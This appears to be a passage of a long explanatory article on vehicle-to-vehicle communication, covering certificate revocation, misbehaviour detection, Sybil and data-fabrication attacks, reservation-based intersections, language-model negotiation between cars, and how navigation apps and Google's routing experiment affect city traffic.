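*Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) notes a gap in this protection. If the authority publishes the list late in the week, anyone who recorded messages earlier that week can link the ones from the revoked device. Revocation is also permanent unless the device enrols again.

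The revocation list needs only one entry of about 40 bytes per device, rather than one per certificate, but it may still become too large for vehicles to store. Brecht and colleagues require each vehicle to store at least 10,000 entries, enough to revoke one vehicle in 30,000. If one in a thousand needed revoking, the list would have 300,000 entries. They suggest marking entries by place and severity so that each vehicle can keep the most relevant ones.

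Vehicles also have to get the list in time. They could pass it to one another as they drive by. In one simulation, a list sent from a single roadside unit spread across the Zurich area within a few hours. But *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes timely distribution as difficult in dense traffic.

Europe avoids the problem by having no such list for vehicles. It uses short-lived certificates and refuses to issue more to a misbehaving device, a method that *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) calls passive revocation. The certificate provider Microsec considers the European scheme simpler and warns that the American list could become a problem as it grows. But under the European method, other vehicles can still accept a bad device's messages until its certificates expire. That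 would be a serious weakness in America, where vehicles may go up to 18 months without collecting new certificates, according to a fact sheet from the University of Virginia.

The two schemes also differ in who is in charge. In Europe, the Commission governs a single policy and a single list of trusted authorities. An auditor, TÜV Informationstechnik (2023), has certified Volkswagen's service against that policy. In North America, a group of electors votes on which top-level authorities to trust, and each provider handles misbehaviour in its own way, according to ISO/TC 204's *Regional Considerations in ITS Cybersecurity*. Two providers could therefore judge the same behaviour differently. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* proposes a common policy.

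### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the sender has approved equipment and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed, but not that the contents are true. USDOT notes that the system secures only the communication, not everything at either end of it. Someone who controls an approved car can change the data before the radio unit signs it.

The designers knew this. Their risk assessment concluded that false messages posed no direct danger to life, because the planned applications would only warn drivers, not control the car. They worried more that drivers annoyed by false warnings would switch the system off. That reasoning was fair for dashboard warnings, but it doesn't cover a truck that brakes on a radio signal from the truck ahead, or a car that adds other cars' detections to its own.

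Vehicles also need misbehaviour detection, which examines the content of messages. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) distinguishes plausibility checks, which look at messages from one sender, from consistency checks, which compare messages from several senders.

Checking whether a reported movement is physically plausible is the test that takes the least computation. A car travelling at 25 metres per second moves 2.5 metres between messages sent a tenth of a second apart. If its reported position jumps 40 metres in that time, the implied speed is 400 metres per second, and the receiver can reject the message. But a careful forger will send a smooth, believable path for a car that isn't there.

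The receiver's own sensors can expose that forgery if they have a clear view of the place. Otherwise the receiver must rely on other vehicles' reports.

### Five honest cars and six false identities

Suppose five honest cars can see the lane beyond a bend, and each reports that it is clear. An attacker has one radio unit with 20 valid certificates for the week. The attacker sends six false reports of a stopped truck in the lane, each signed with a different certificate. All eleven messages pass the signature check, and a receiving car that follows the majority brakes because six reports outnumber five.

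Weighing the evidence by probability also gives the wrong answer if the receiver treats several reports from one device as independent. Suppose that a truck is as likely to be there as not, and that each report multiplies the odds of the version it supports by four. The six reports multiply the odds of a truck by 4⁶ and the other five divide them by 4⁵, which leaves odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the receiver could identify the six reports as coming from one device, it would count them once. The odds of a truck would then be 4 to 4⁵, or 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%.

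A single device can pose as 20 cars by using its whole batch of 20 certificates at once, and so outvote 19 honest cars. Security engineers call this a Sybil attack. Brecht and colleagues recognised that certificates valid at the same time make it possible, but accepted the risk because the alternative, certificates valid for only five minutes each, was wasteful.

A linkage authority could immediately identify the six certificates as belonging to one device, but the vehicle approaching the bend isn't authorised to query it. The misbehaviour authority is, but by the time it has done so, the vehicle has braked or driven on. The rule that stops strangers from tracking a car also stops nearby vehicles from telling whether several certificates belong to the same device.

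The receiver has some evidence of its own. Six messages from one antenna arrive with similar signal properties even though the senders claim to be in six different places, and much of the research on false identities uses this similarity. An honest car's camera can also expose a false identity by showing empty road where that car claims to be.

A single device could also use several false identities to report an honest car for misbehaviour. Each report includes the reporter's certificate, so the misbehaviour authority could check whether several reports came from one device before revoking any certificates.

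### Fabricated objects in shared perception

Collective perception lets a dishonest participant misreport other objects as well as itself. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested whether one approved car could make another detect a nonexistent vehicle, or miss a real one, by altering the laser data or processed features it shared. In simulations with three to five connected cars, the alterations worked in 86 to 99% of scenes, depending on the method. The team also replayed data recorded by three real cars at a test site. In one replay, Baidu's driving software stopped for a vehicle that wasn't there. In another, it failed to give way to a real one and the test ended in a collision.

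Besides saving radio capacity, sharing lists of objects made it harder for attackers to hide a real object. They succeeded in only 0.3% of scenes, because a single honest car's report kept the object on the merged list. But adding an invented object to a list worked nearly every time.

In the team's defence, every car also shares a simple map of about 10 kilobytes that marks each patch of road as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving car first discards any patch that one car marks free and another marks occupied, except that it always trusts its own map. It then compares the combined map with the objects it has detected. An object on road marked free is suspect, and so is an occupied patch where the car has detected nothing. The procedure takes 92 milliseconds, slightly less than one turn of the laser scanner.

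The defence detected 91.5% of attacks, with false alarms below 3%. The 91.5% seems to count only attacks that had fooled the car, since the detection rate across all scenes was between 81 and 84% for the main methods. Most false alarms concerned things more than 60 metres from any honest car, where they matter less. False alarms were more common for small objects, with a rate about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles.

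The method needs at least one honest car that can see the location in question. In the simulations, honest cars' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the target car and 95.6% within 30 metres. Real roads, where perhaps one vehicle in seventeen has a radio, will seldom have as many cars sharing maps. The maps can also show that two cars disagree, but not which one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues considered settling such disagreements by majority vote and found this limited, because dishonest cars may outnumber honest ones. An attacker can also send the altered data only to its victim, so nearby cars never receive it and can't dispute it.

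Later attacks are subtler. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes one that changes the apparent position and orientation of objects, evades anomaly checks and builds up over time until the car does something unsafe. These checks have to tolerate small disagreements because even uncompromised cars' clocks and positions never match perfectly, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. The paper proposes a defence that examines each object separately and better detects such local changes. It also argues that researchers should test how the car drives, not only what it detects.

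### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released a video of a handcart full of smartphones rolling slowly along nearly empty streets, including one outside Google's office. On Google Maps, the streets turned from green to red. NDTV reported that Google Maps inferred traffic from the number and speed of phones on a street. Weckert (2020) explains in *Google Maps Hacks* that the cart held 99 second-hand phones and that the false jam could send drivers another way.

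Some people doubted the video, but Weckert confirmed in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that it was real. Google replied good-humouredly that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but hadn't yet worked out how to identify wagons (Android Authority, 2020).

All 99 phones were real and none had to send a false position or speed, so neither a perfect test for false identities nor signatures would have exposed them. The mistake was treating each phone as a car. A plausibility check might have caught it, because 99 cars spaced 7 metres apart fill almost 700 metres of lane, while these phones fitted into a handcart. The check would still have to allow for a full, slow-moving bus, which also puts dozens of phones in one place.

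### Honest cars with faulty equipment

Brecht and colleagues give the example of a bad actor who reports a car as being three metres to the left of its true position, so that it appears to be in the path of oncoming traffic. Satellite positioning is often wrong by that much without any tampering. An approaching driver gets the same false alarm either way, so the same checks have to catch both. USDOT describes a system for detecting both intentional and unintentional misbehaviour, which puts a device on the revocation list once its misbehaviour passes a threshold.

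The checks work less well on unintentional errors, at least for distant objects. Across whole scenes, the shared maps revealed only about 40% of the real objects that cars had missed, mainly because the rest were beyond the 50 metres that each map covers.

Permanent revocation is also a harsh response to a loose sensor. In *Episodic Encounters Featuring Unfamiliar Players*, Wunderlich proposes that vehicles earn trust through their conduct. A vehicle gains trust when it does what it announced and loses some when its faulty sensors spoil a shared obstacle map. Presumably it could regain trust after a repair. This seems fairer to the owner, but it requires a record of conduct that follows the vehicle from one encounter to the next, and pseudonym certificates are designed to prevent such tracking.

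Agreement among neighbours offers little protection against a fault that many cars share. Suppose a software update makes 50,000 cars of one model place everything three metres too far left. Two of them detecting the same parked van would report the same wrong position, and if enough of them were on the road, they would outvote the cars that had it right. Revoking all their certificates would take five times as many revocation list entries as some vehicles can store, so the maker would have to correct the software.

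## Crossing an intersection without traffic lights

If vehicles can trust the messages they receive, they can use them to share road space as well as to warn of hazards. Intersections are an obvious place to try this because traffic lights stop some streams of traffic so that others can cross, and cars often wait at red while most of the intersection is empty.

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes replacing traffic lights with reservations. A computer at the intersection, called the intersection manager, divides the area where the roads cross into a grid of tiles. Each automated car reserves each tile on its path for the time it will be on it.

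### How a reservation works

1. An approaching car sends a request. It gives the time and speed at which it expects to arrive, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and which way it wants to turn.
2. The manager simulates the crossing in small time steps and notes which tiles the car would cover at each step, plus a safety margin. It first tries a crossing in which the car accelerates as hard as it can, and then one at constant speed.
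3. If those tiles are free at those times, the manager books them and sends a confirmation, which tells the car which lane to leave by and how to accelerate. If another car has booked any of them, the manager refuses.
4. A refused car slows down and asks again after a pause of up to half a second. No car may enter without a reservation.

A lost message costs time but can't cause a collision, because a car that receives no answer assumes that it has no reservation.

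In this example, two roads with one lane each way cross on four tiles, each 5 metres square, and traffic drives on the right. Three cars, each 5 metres long, request the same arrival time. Cars A and B travel at 20 metres per second, so each occupies a tile for half a second and reaches its second tile a quarter of a second after its first. The table leaves out safety margins.

| Request | Path | Tiles and times in seconds | Answer |
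|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | Southbound, straight on | North-west 0–0.5, south-west 0.25–0.75 | Granted |
| Car B | Westbound, straight on | North-east 0–0.5, north-west 0.25–0.75 | Refused, because A has the north-west tile until 0.5 |
| Car C | Northbound, turning right | South-east only | Granted |
| Car B again | As before, 0.25 s later | North-east 0.25–0.75, north-west 0.5–1.0 | Granted |

If B is 100 metres away when the manager rejects its request, it can arrive the quarter of a second later by averaging 19 metres per second instead of 20. At a traffic light, either A or B would have had a red light. Car C sent its request after B but enters the intersection first. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) gives a similar example of cars crossing in a different order from their requests.

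The basic policy is first come, first served, and early versions produced unwelcome emergent behaviour. These versions required cars to hold a constant speed across the intersection, so a car that had slowed down after a refusal crossed slowly and kept its tiles for longer, which made a refusal more likely for the next car. With a coarse grid and heavy traffic, cars crossed more and more slowly until the intersection locked up. Dresner and Stone fixed this by letting cars accelerate while crossing.

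Another early fault let cars further back in a lane book tiles that the car at the front needed, even though they couldn't get past it. The manager now estimates each car's distance from the intersection by multiplying its arrival speed by the time left until it arrives. After refusing one car, it also refuses any car in the same lane that seems further away, until the nearer one has a reservation.

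### Simulated delays

Dresner and Stone measured delay as the extra travel time the intersection causes. In a simulation with three lanes in each of four directions and a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, the average delay under the reservation system rose to 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. A simulated stop sign added about 3 seconds even in light traffic.

To compare reservations with traffic lights, they simulated a smaller intersection with one lane each way and lights on cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. When about one car arrived per second, traffic exceeded the lights' capacity at every cycle length and queues kept growing. Reservations on a grid of just four tiles added less than a tenth of a second of delay per car. The comparison somewhat favours reservations because the simulated lights ran on fixed cycles, whereas many real ones adjust to traffic.

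The saving comes from letting cars pass very close to one another at speed. Cars in the intersection must ignore their own sensor readings of crossing traffic, since a planned near miss looks just like an imminent collision. This makes a breakdown dangerous. Dresner and Stone simulated one car stopping abruptly in an intersection with six lanes in each direction. If the manager did nothing, an average of 90.9 cars crashed within a minute. If it stopped granting reservations, the average fell to 3.2, and if every car also received an emergency stop message, it fell to 1.8. These figures assume that the manager registers the crash immediately. With a delay of five seconds, the message no longer helped.

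A car that receives the emergency message goes back to relying on its own sensors, and brakes if it detects a collision coming. This is a form of adjustable autonomy, in which the share of decisions left to each machine changes with the situation. The cars give up some independence to cross quickly and get it back when the plan fails.

Dresner and Stone estimate that the system would still cut intersection collisions by more than 80%, because driver error causes over 95% of accidents today. The estimate assumes that driving software makes no errors of its own, which is too optimistic.

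### When traffic lights do better

First come, first served is fair to each car but can be bad for traffic as a whole. Levin and colleagues give the example of a three-lane main road crossing a one-lane side road. In six seconds, either six cars can cross from the main road or two from the side road, because each side-road car blocks all three lanes. Cars arrive on both roads at these maximum rates for 12 seconds, 12 on the main road and four on the side road.

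A sensible traffic light lets the main road go first. The 12 main-road cars lose no time, and the four side-road cars wait 12 seconds each, for a total of 48 seconds. A first-come, first-served rule alternates between the roads, so three main-road cars and one side-road car cross every 6 seconds. Eight cars then wait 6 seconds each and four wait 12, for a total of 96 seconds.

Reservations can also break up a group of cars that synchronised lights would have kept moving. In a second example, two cars on a long, empty side road know their arrival time early, so they book first. Six cars on the main road are still crossing the previous intersection and can't book yet. The six cars lose 36 seconds in total, or 6 each, whereas with lights the two side-road cars would have lost 12 seconds in total.

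Traffic lights can also outperform reservations on realistic road networks. Levin and colleagues found this on two networks taken from planning data, but reservations did much better on the street grid of downtown Austin, where the crossing roads are more alike. Faster intersections also change which routes drivers choose, and in one theoretical case, selfish route choice produced a queue that grew without limit.

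These results count against the first-come, first-served rule more than against reservations. The manager can apply any rule for choosing between cars, and cars don't need to know which one it is using. It can even imitate a traffic light, so some reservation policy always does at least as well as the lights, but that policy is hard to find for a particular intersection. *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles* (Levin, 2017) proposes that the manager assign reservations itself instead of accepting or refusing requests one at a time. A city could also use reservations at some intersections and lights at others, and *Optimal Placement of Reservation-Based Intersections in Urban Networks* looks for the mixture that gives the shortest total travel time.

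### Human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists

Human drivers can't book tiles or follow a timetable accurate to a fraction of a second, so the pure reservation system would never let them cross. Dresner and Stone therefore designed a hybrid that keeps the lights for human drivers. An automated car that will arrive on green gets a reservation automatically. If it will arrive on red, the manager checks the grid as usual, but treats a tile as taken if a car with a green light could use it. Automated cars can then drive through a red light when the way is clear.

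The hybrid works with any mixture of human-driven and automated cars, but most of the benefit comes only when few drivers are human. In the simulation, when half the drivers were human, automated cars waited only slightly less than human drivers. Average delays fell sharply once fewer than one driver in ten was human, because the lights could then turn green for one lane at a time and leave more tiles free.

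This puts human drivers at a disadvantage. When they made up 5% of traffic, they waited far longer than average, and in light traffic they waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights. Dresner and Stone think the gain to the other 95% far outweighs these delays. They are probably right about total time saved, but the trade-off is harder to defend if the remaining 5% are people who can't afford an automated car.

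One proposal is to give pedestrians and cyclists the usual push-button signals. This would keep people safe but use up a good deal of the time that reservations save. A road with three lanes each way is about 21 metres wide, and someone walking at 1.2 metres per second takes 17.5 seconds to cross it. If somebody presses the button once a minute, that side of the intersection is closed to cars 29% of the time. The delay of 0.35 seconds comes from a simulation in which nobody crosses on foot. Reservations therefore look far more promising where two large roads meet outside a town than in a busy town centre.

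### Paying to go first

Dresner and Stone give ambulances and fire engines priority by granting reservations only to vehicles in the lanes where an emergency vehicle is approaching, which also clears the cars ahead of it. Emergency vehicles identify themselves in their reservation requests, so the system needs cryptographic protection to stop ordinary drivers from posing as one.

For everyone else, several researchers propose auctions. In the version Mariani and colleagues describe, each car bids real money or road credits for the tiles and times it needs. The manager lets cars through if their paths don't conflict, and otherwise chooses the highest bidder. Someone late for a flight could then outbid a person out for a drive, who might bid nothing.

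If drivers bid real money, though, a high bid may reflect wealth more than urgency, and a person who can't pay might wait a very long time. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) discusses such questions. Giving every driver the same number of credits would be fairer, since each would have to choose which trips mattered most. Letting bids rise with waiting time would ensure everyone got across eventually.

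In *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Levin and Boyles found that much of the improvement of auctions over first come, first served came from their random element, which gave longer queues a larger share of the intersection. A lottery could therefore provide much of the same benefit without charging anyone.

### Coordinating without a manager

An intersection manager needs equipment at every intersection. To avoid that cost, *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes a system in which the cars coordinate among themselves. Researchers have since suggested several ways for cars to do this.

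In a proposal that Mariani and colleagues describe, cars approaching an intersection elect a temporary leader by radio, using factors such as each car's speed and distance from the intersection. For a fixed period, the leader decides which cars cross. Planning is still centralized, but it needs no roadside computer. However, the other cars must trust a stranger's car, and a device posing as several cars could distort the election.

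Cars can also plan their crossings by solving a shared optimisation problem. Each car computes a plan for its own crossing, sends it to the cars it might meet and adjusts it as their plans change, until all the plans are compatible. No car has authority over the others. The cars have to settle the plans before the first one reaches the intersection.

A third possibility is to train cars to behave well together without explicit agreement. Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, did this in six kinds of simulated traffic where only some of the cars were automated. The trained cars typically improved traffic by 15 to 60% compared with human driving. Some of their emergent behaviour resembled a traffic signal, although the system had no manager. Yan and colleagues then worked out simpler, readable rules that imitated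 what the cars had learned, which would make such behaviour easier to check.

### Negotiating in words

Fixed message formats can express only what their designers anticipated. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would let cars discuss an unusual situation in ordinary sentences. *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a driving system that does this.

Each car broadcasts its planned path. The system groups cars whose paths may conflict, and the cars in each group take turns sending messages that state what they intend to do or ask another car to give way. An evaluator running on one of the cars turns these messages into a plan for each car and scores the plans for agreement, safety and efficiency. It sends criticisms back to the cars for another round of messages, and this repeats until they agree. A separate, faster program on each car converts the agreed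 intention into a path and keeps the car driving while the cars exchange messages.

Liu and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 92 tasks in which two to eight cars had overlapping routes. A task succeeded if the cars finished their routes without a collision.

| Situation | Fixed traffic rules | Negotiation in words |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 72% | 72% |
| Merging | 90% | 92% |
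| Changing lanes | 25% | 50% |
| All tasks | 72% | 80% |

At intersections, then, talking was no more successful than fixed rules. Its advantage came almost entirely from changing lanes, where the rules did badly.

Success also depended heavily on how the cars organised their negotiations. Without any negotiation, 13% of tasks succeeded. When cars negotiated without first forming groups, they kept stopping and completed about a tenth of their routes, and no tasks succeeded. This version was fairly safe, with few collisions, but failed the test of liveness. Forming groups raised the success rate to 65%, and adding the evaluator's criticism raised it to 80%.

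Speed is another concern. In later tests by another team, CoLMDriver took an average of 4.8 seconds per planning step, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 66 metres. Liu and colleagues reported that allowing for computing delays in merging reduced performance only slightly, because the faster program keeps driving the car in the meantime. But an agreement that takes several seconds to reach may no longer fit the traffic. *CoLMIN* (2026) proposes another negotiation system, designed for several cars in changing traffic.

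### Checking a joint plan while it runs

Cars may break an agreement or agree on an unsafe plan, so some protection has to come from outside the negotiation. In *COSAFE*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a roadside computer that lets cars drive themselves and intervenes only when their plans conflict.

Several times a second, each participating car uploads its position, its planned path and a summary of what its sensors detect. The roadside computer combines these with its own observations and predicts everyone's movements for the next three seconds. It checks for likely collisions, cars about to ignore a stop signal, cars that have stopped for no reason, and deadlocks, in which each car in a circle waits for the next. It then searches for a combination of new paths for the cars at risk, with braking as the last resort. The other cars keep their own plans. Here too autonomy is adjustable,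 because a car follows orders only while the computer classifies the car's own plan as unsafe.

Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe with seven driving systems on 46 simulated routes from the set Liu's team created. Safety violations fell by 87.8%. The driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for violations, rose by an average of 70%. With CoLMDriver, collisions fell from 18 to 6 and deadlocks from 7 to 1, though its success rate at intersections stayed at 72%.

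They also tried an existing safety program that checks each car separately. With one driving system, it cut collisions from 133 to 26 but raised deadlocks from 1 to 16, because the cars gave way to one another without deciding who should go. With another driving system, choosing new paths for each car independently raised collisions from 21 to 82, while choosing the paths jointly reduced them to 2. This is strong evidence, at least in simulation, that a safety check designed for one car can make a group less safe.

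About one in six of CoSafe's interventions was unnecessary. The system still helped, though less, when messages arrived half a second late or when 30% of them were lost. Wang and colleagues did not test forged messages, which could be serious in a system that takes control of cars.

### From simulation to real roads

The results for reservations, learned coordination, language-model negotiation and CoSafe all come from calculation or simulation. Yan and colleagues did not expect controllers like theirs to transfer to real traffic in the near future. Researchers have tried parts of the idea with physical vehicles. In 2010, Stone's group had a real automated car cross an intersection alongside simulated cars. At the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge in the Netherlands, teams' cars exchanged messages so that one could turn at a T-junction on a road closed to other traffic.

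In everyday traffic, cars still cross by obeying lights and signs or by watching one another. Robotaxis do the same, and they have had trouble when a power cut turned the lights off. The radio equipment that American cities are adding to their traffic lights could in principle also carry reservation requests. But a city that installed the hybrid system today would gain little, because nearly all drivers at its intersections are human.

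## Navigation apps and the planning of a whole city's traffic

Navigation apps already influence which routes millions of drivers take. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) reports that, as of 2022, Google Maps had over 2 billion monthly users and China's Gaode Map had 730 million. A navigation app uses the positions and speeds of the phones running it to estimate how long each road takes, then shows each driver a fast route. The drivers don't communicate with one another, but each driver's route affects the others' travel times.

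### When nobody can gain by switching

Drivers are in a user equilibrium when none of them can arrive sooner by switching routes. They are in a system optimum when their total travel time is as low as possible. The two often differ, because a driver who joins a busy road delays everyone behind but doesn't lose that time themselves. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) therefore treats congestion as an externality, a harm that one person's decision imposes on people who had no say in it.

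In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow everyone down for this reason. In the usual version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination, through either town A or town B. The route through A starts with a stretch that takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it, followed by one that always takes 45 minutes. The route through B starts with a 45-minute stretch, followed by a T/100 stretch.

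With 2,000 drivers on each route, everyone needs 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can gain by switching. Then the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to use it covers both T/100 stretches and needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others do the same until all 4,000 use the link and each needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody switches back to an old route, because that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

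If all the drivers ignored the link, each would save 15 minutes but would also be tempted to use it. In the system optimum, 500 drivers take the link and need 45 minutes, the other 3,500 need 67.5, and the average is 64.7.

The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if the delay on every road is constant or rises in a straight line with traffic, the total travel time at user equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum. In Braess's example it is 1.24 times the optimum. Two roads are enough to reach the limit. Suppose one always takes 40 minutes and the other takes T/100 minutes. All 4,000 drivers use the second road because it is never slower, and each needs 40 minutes. If half of them took the first road, they would still need 40 minutes, but the other half would need only 20, for an average of 30.

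A toll worth 20 minutes of a driver's time on the second road would produce the better split, because travel time and toll together would then be worth 40 minutes on either road.

Real delays rise more steeply as a road fills up. If they rise with the fourth power of traffic, a common assumption in engineering, the limit is about 2.15 instead of 4/3. Cities may do much better than this worst case. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) found routing in Singapore fairly efficient, but did not establish whether other cities are similar. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a study in which routes close to the social optimum cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, or one to three minutes per trip.

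### One forecast for everyone

Without an app, drivers find the faster routes by trial and error, and many never discover the back roads. Apps bring traffic closer to a user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching routes. Between 2014 and 2017, traffic on one exit ramp of Interstate 210 near Los Angeles tripled, while travel times on the motorway and some local alternatives evened out, probably because more drivers were using navigation apps.

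Apps can also push traffic past the equilibrium, because drivers who act on a forecast change the traffic it describes. Suppose 2,000 drivers set out every ten minutes and choose between two identical roads, each of which takes 10 + T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The app sends all its users to the road that fewer drivers in the previous group took. Everyone else splits evenly.

| Share of drivers using the app | Cars on the recommended road and the other | Minutes on each | Average trip |
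|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 and 1,000 | 20 and 20 | 20 minutes |
| 20% | 1,200 and 800 | 22 and 18 | 20.4 minutes |
| 50% | 1,500 and 500 | 25 and 15 | 22.5 minutes |
| All | 2,000 and 0 | 30 and 10 | 30 minutes |

The next group gets the opposite advice, and traffic swings back and forth between the roads. The average delay grows with the square of the app's share of drivers, so the same rule does little harm when few drivers use the app but a great deal when many do. *Re-routing game* (2024) warns that models based on average behaviour can be badly wrong because they leave out the correlation between drivers' responses.

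Real swings are gentler because drivers set out at different times, use different apps and sometimes ignore the directions. But KQED, a Californian broadcaster, says the apps cause new jams because they lack predictive routing and so don't account for the effect of sending 200 cars down one residential street.

The simplest remedy is for the app to assign each user to one of the two roads at random, so that about 1,000 cars take each. *Urban traffic dynamic rerouting framework* (2021) describes more refined methods that divide drivers among several good routes, because giving all drivers the same route tends only to move the jam. An app can also look for a forecast that will still be right after drivers have acted on it. In the example, that forecast is 20 minutes on both roads.

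Both remedies stop the swing, but they lead only to a user equilibrium. When the roads differ, as in the pair where one takes 40 minutes and the other T/100, reaching the system optimum means sending some drivers on a slower route than they could have taken.

### Main roads and side streets

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. The researchers requested routes from real services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and varied the share of drivers who followed those routes from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge. They ran each case ten times.

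When everyone followed a service, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell when a moderate number of drivers followed a service, but the benefit usually shrank or disappeared once more than 60 to 80% did. In Rome, emissions were 9% higher when everyone used Bing Maps than when no one used a service, but in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19 to 22% when everyone used them. TomTom's eco-routing, which considers each driver's fuel use, followed much the same pattern as the other services.

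The simulated traffic moved towards main roads, but the team requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic and did not react to live jams. Drivers mostly divert to side streets when the main road is unusually slow, so the result may not contradict the usual complaint that apps fill side streets.

In a simulation that Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, presented in 2017, total time in traffic rose after a motorway crash when only 20% of drivers used apps (Bliss, 2019, *MapLab*). The diverted cars clogged the exit ramps, and the queues backed up into the motorway and delayed drivers who had stayed on it. Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues, including Bayen, later found more benefit from rerouting. In the simulations in their 2024 paper, *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, traffic did best when 30 to 60% of drivers changed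 route during the trip. The best share probably depends on how much spare room the side streets and ramps have, so neither figure can safely be applied to another city.

Travel time also leaves out much of what bothers residents. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists noise, pollution, danger outside schools, blocked access to hospitals and the cost of repairing roads not designed for through traffic. In Fremont, California, city engineers watched Waze send drivers off Interstate 680 and past a high school around the time classes ended, according to ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*. In another test, Google Maps offered commuters a detour that cut a 32-minute drive to 28 minutes.

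### Google's ten-city experiment

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in which Google changed the routes that Google Maps recommended in ten large American cities. In each city, the team picked about 100 regularly congested road segments. On some days the app added an artificial penalty to routes through those segments, which made it more likely to recommend alternatives with a similar travel time on similar kinds of road. On other days it worked as usual. The change affected fewer than 2% of trips.

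Alternating whole days was a sensible design. If Google had changed the advice for randomly chosen drivers on the same day, those left on the busy road would also have benefited from the diversion, and the comparison would have understated the effect.

Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5 to 1%. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds still rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak times. Speeds on targeted roads rose most in Los Angeles, by about 4.6%, according to iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden*. In San Francisco, the app moved some drivers from Highway 101 to Interstate 280, and some of them lost time.

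This is stronger evidence than a simulation because it comes from real drivers on public roads. But the company was studying its own product, and outsiders can't check the trip data. A comparison of alternating days also can't measure long-run effects, such as the extra traffic that faster roads may attract.

### Retiming traffic lights

Google's Project Green Light uses Google Maps data to suggest improvements to the existing timing of traffic lights, without changing drivers' routes. The software models how traffic moves through an intersection and may suggest giving one direction more green time or coordinating neighbouring lights. For lights 300 metres apart and cars travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the second light should turn green about 22 seconds after the first. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports that the project was running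 in 18 cities and that a city engineer can put a recommendation into effect in as little as five minutes.

Boston has used Project Green Light since April 2024 and has retimed signals at 114 intersections. The traffic-data company INRIX evaluated the second phase for the city and found that delay at the newly retimed intersections fell by 13.5% on average and unnecessary stops by 20%, according to City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. The announcement gives no figures for similar intersections that the city left alone, so some of the improvement may have other causes. Boston's engineers also make more than 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month.

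Liu, the researcher behind a similar tool, warns against reading much into such percentages. He explains in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that his tool did well in Birmingham, Michigan, largely because the town's lights ran on fixed timings based on old traffic counts. Boston's results may likewise reflect its old timings as much as Google's software.

Engineers can also reject the advice. Seattle reversed at least one change that made traffic worse, and Manchester's engineers ignored most suggestions, according to RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026). The software had not accounted for things like bus routes and a nearby school. A public employee decides whether to accept each recommendation, so Green Light has a clear line of responsibility that the routing experiment lacked.

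### May an app choose the slower route?

Google did not tell drivers in the ten cities that they were part of an experiment, as Vezess' *Beismerte a Google* (2026) notes. RedState, a conservative opinion site, objects that the company treated people's commutes as a resource to redistribute without asking them. Arora and Kreidieh answer, in effect, that everyone on the road benefits, whether or not they use the app.

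On the reported figures, a typical driver would gain time overall from Google's diversions. RedState reports that diverted drivers lose about 30 seconds a trip and that the average saving is 0.25% of travel time. Suppose someone makes 500 half-hour trips a year and the app diverts 2% of them. That driver loses 5 minutes on the ten diverted trips and saves about 37 minutes over the year. Drivers whose commute always passes one of the chosen segments would do worse, because the app would divert them repeatedly. A fair scheme would have to spread the detours across different drivers.

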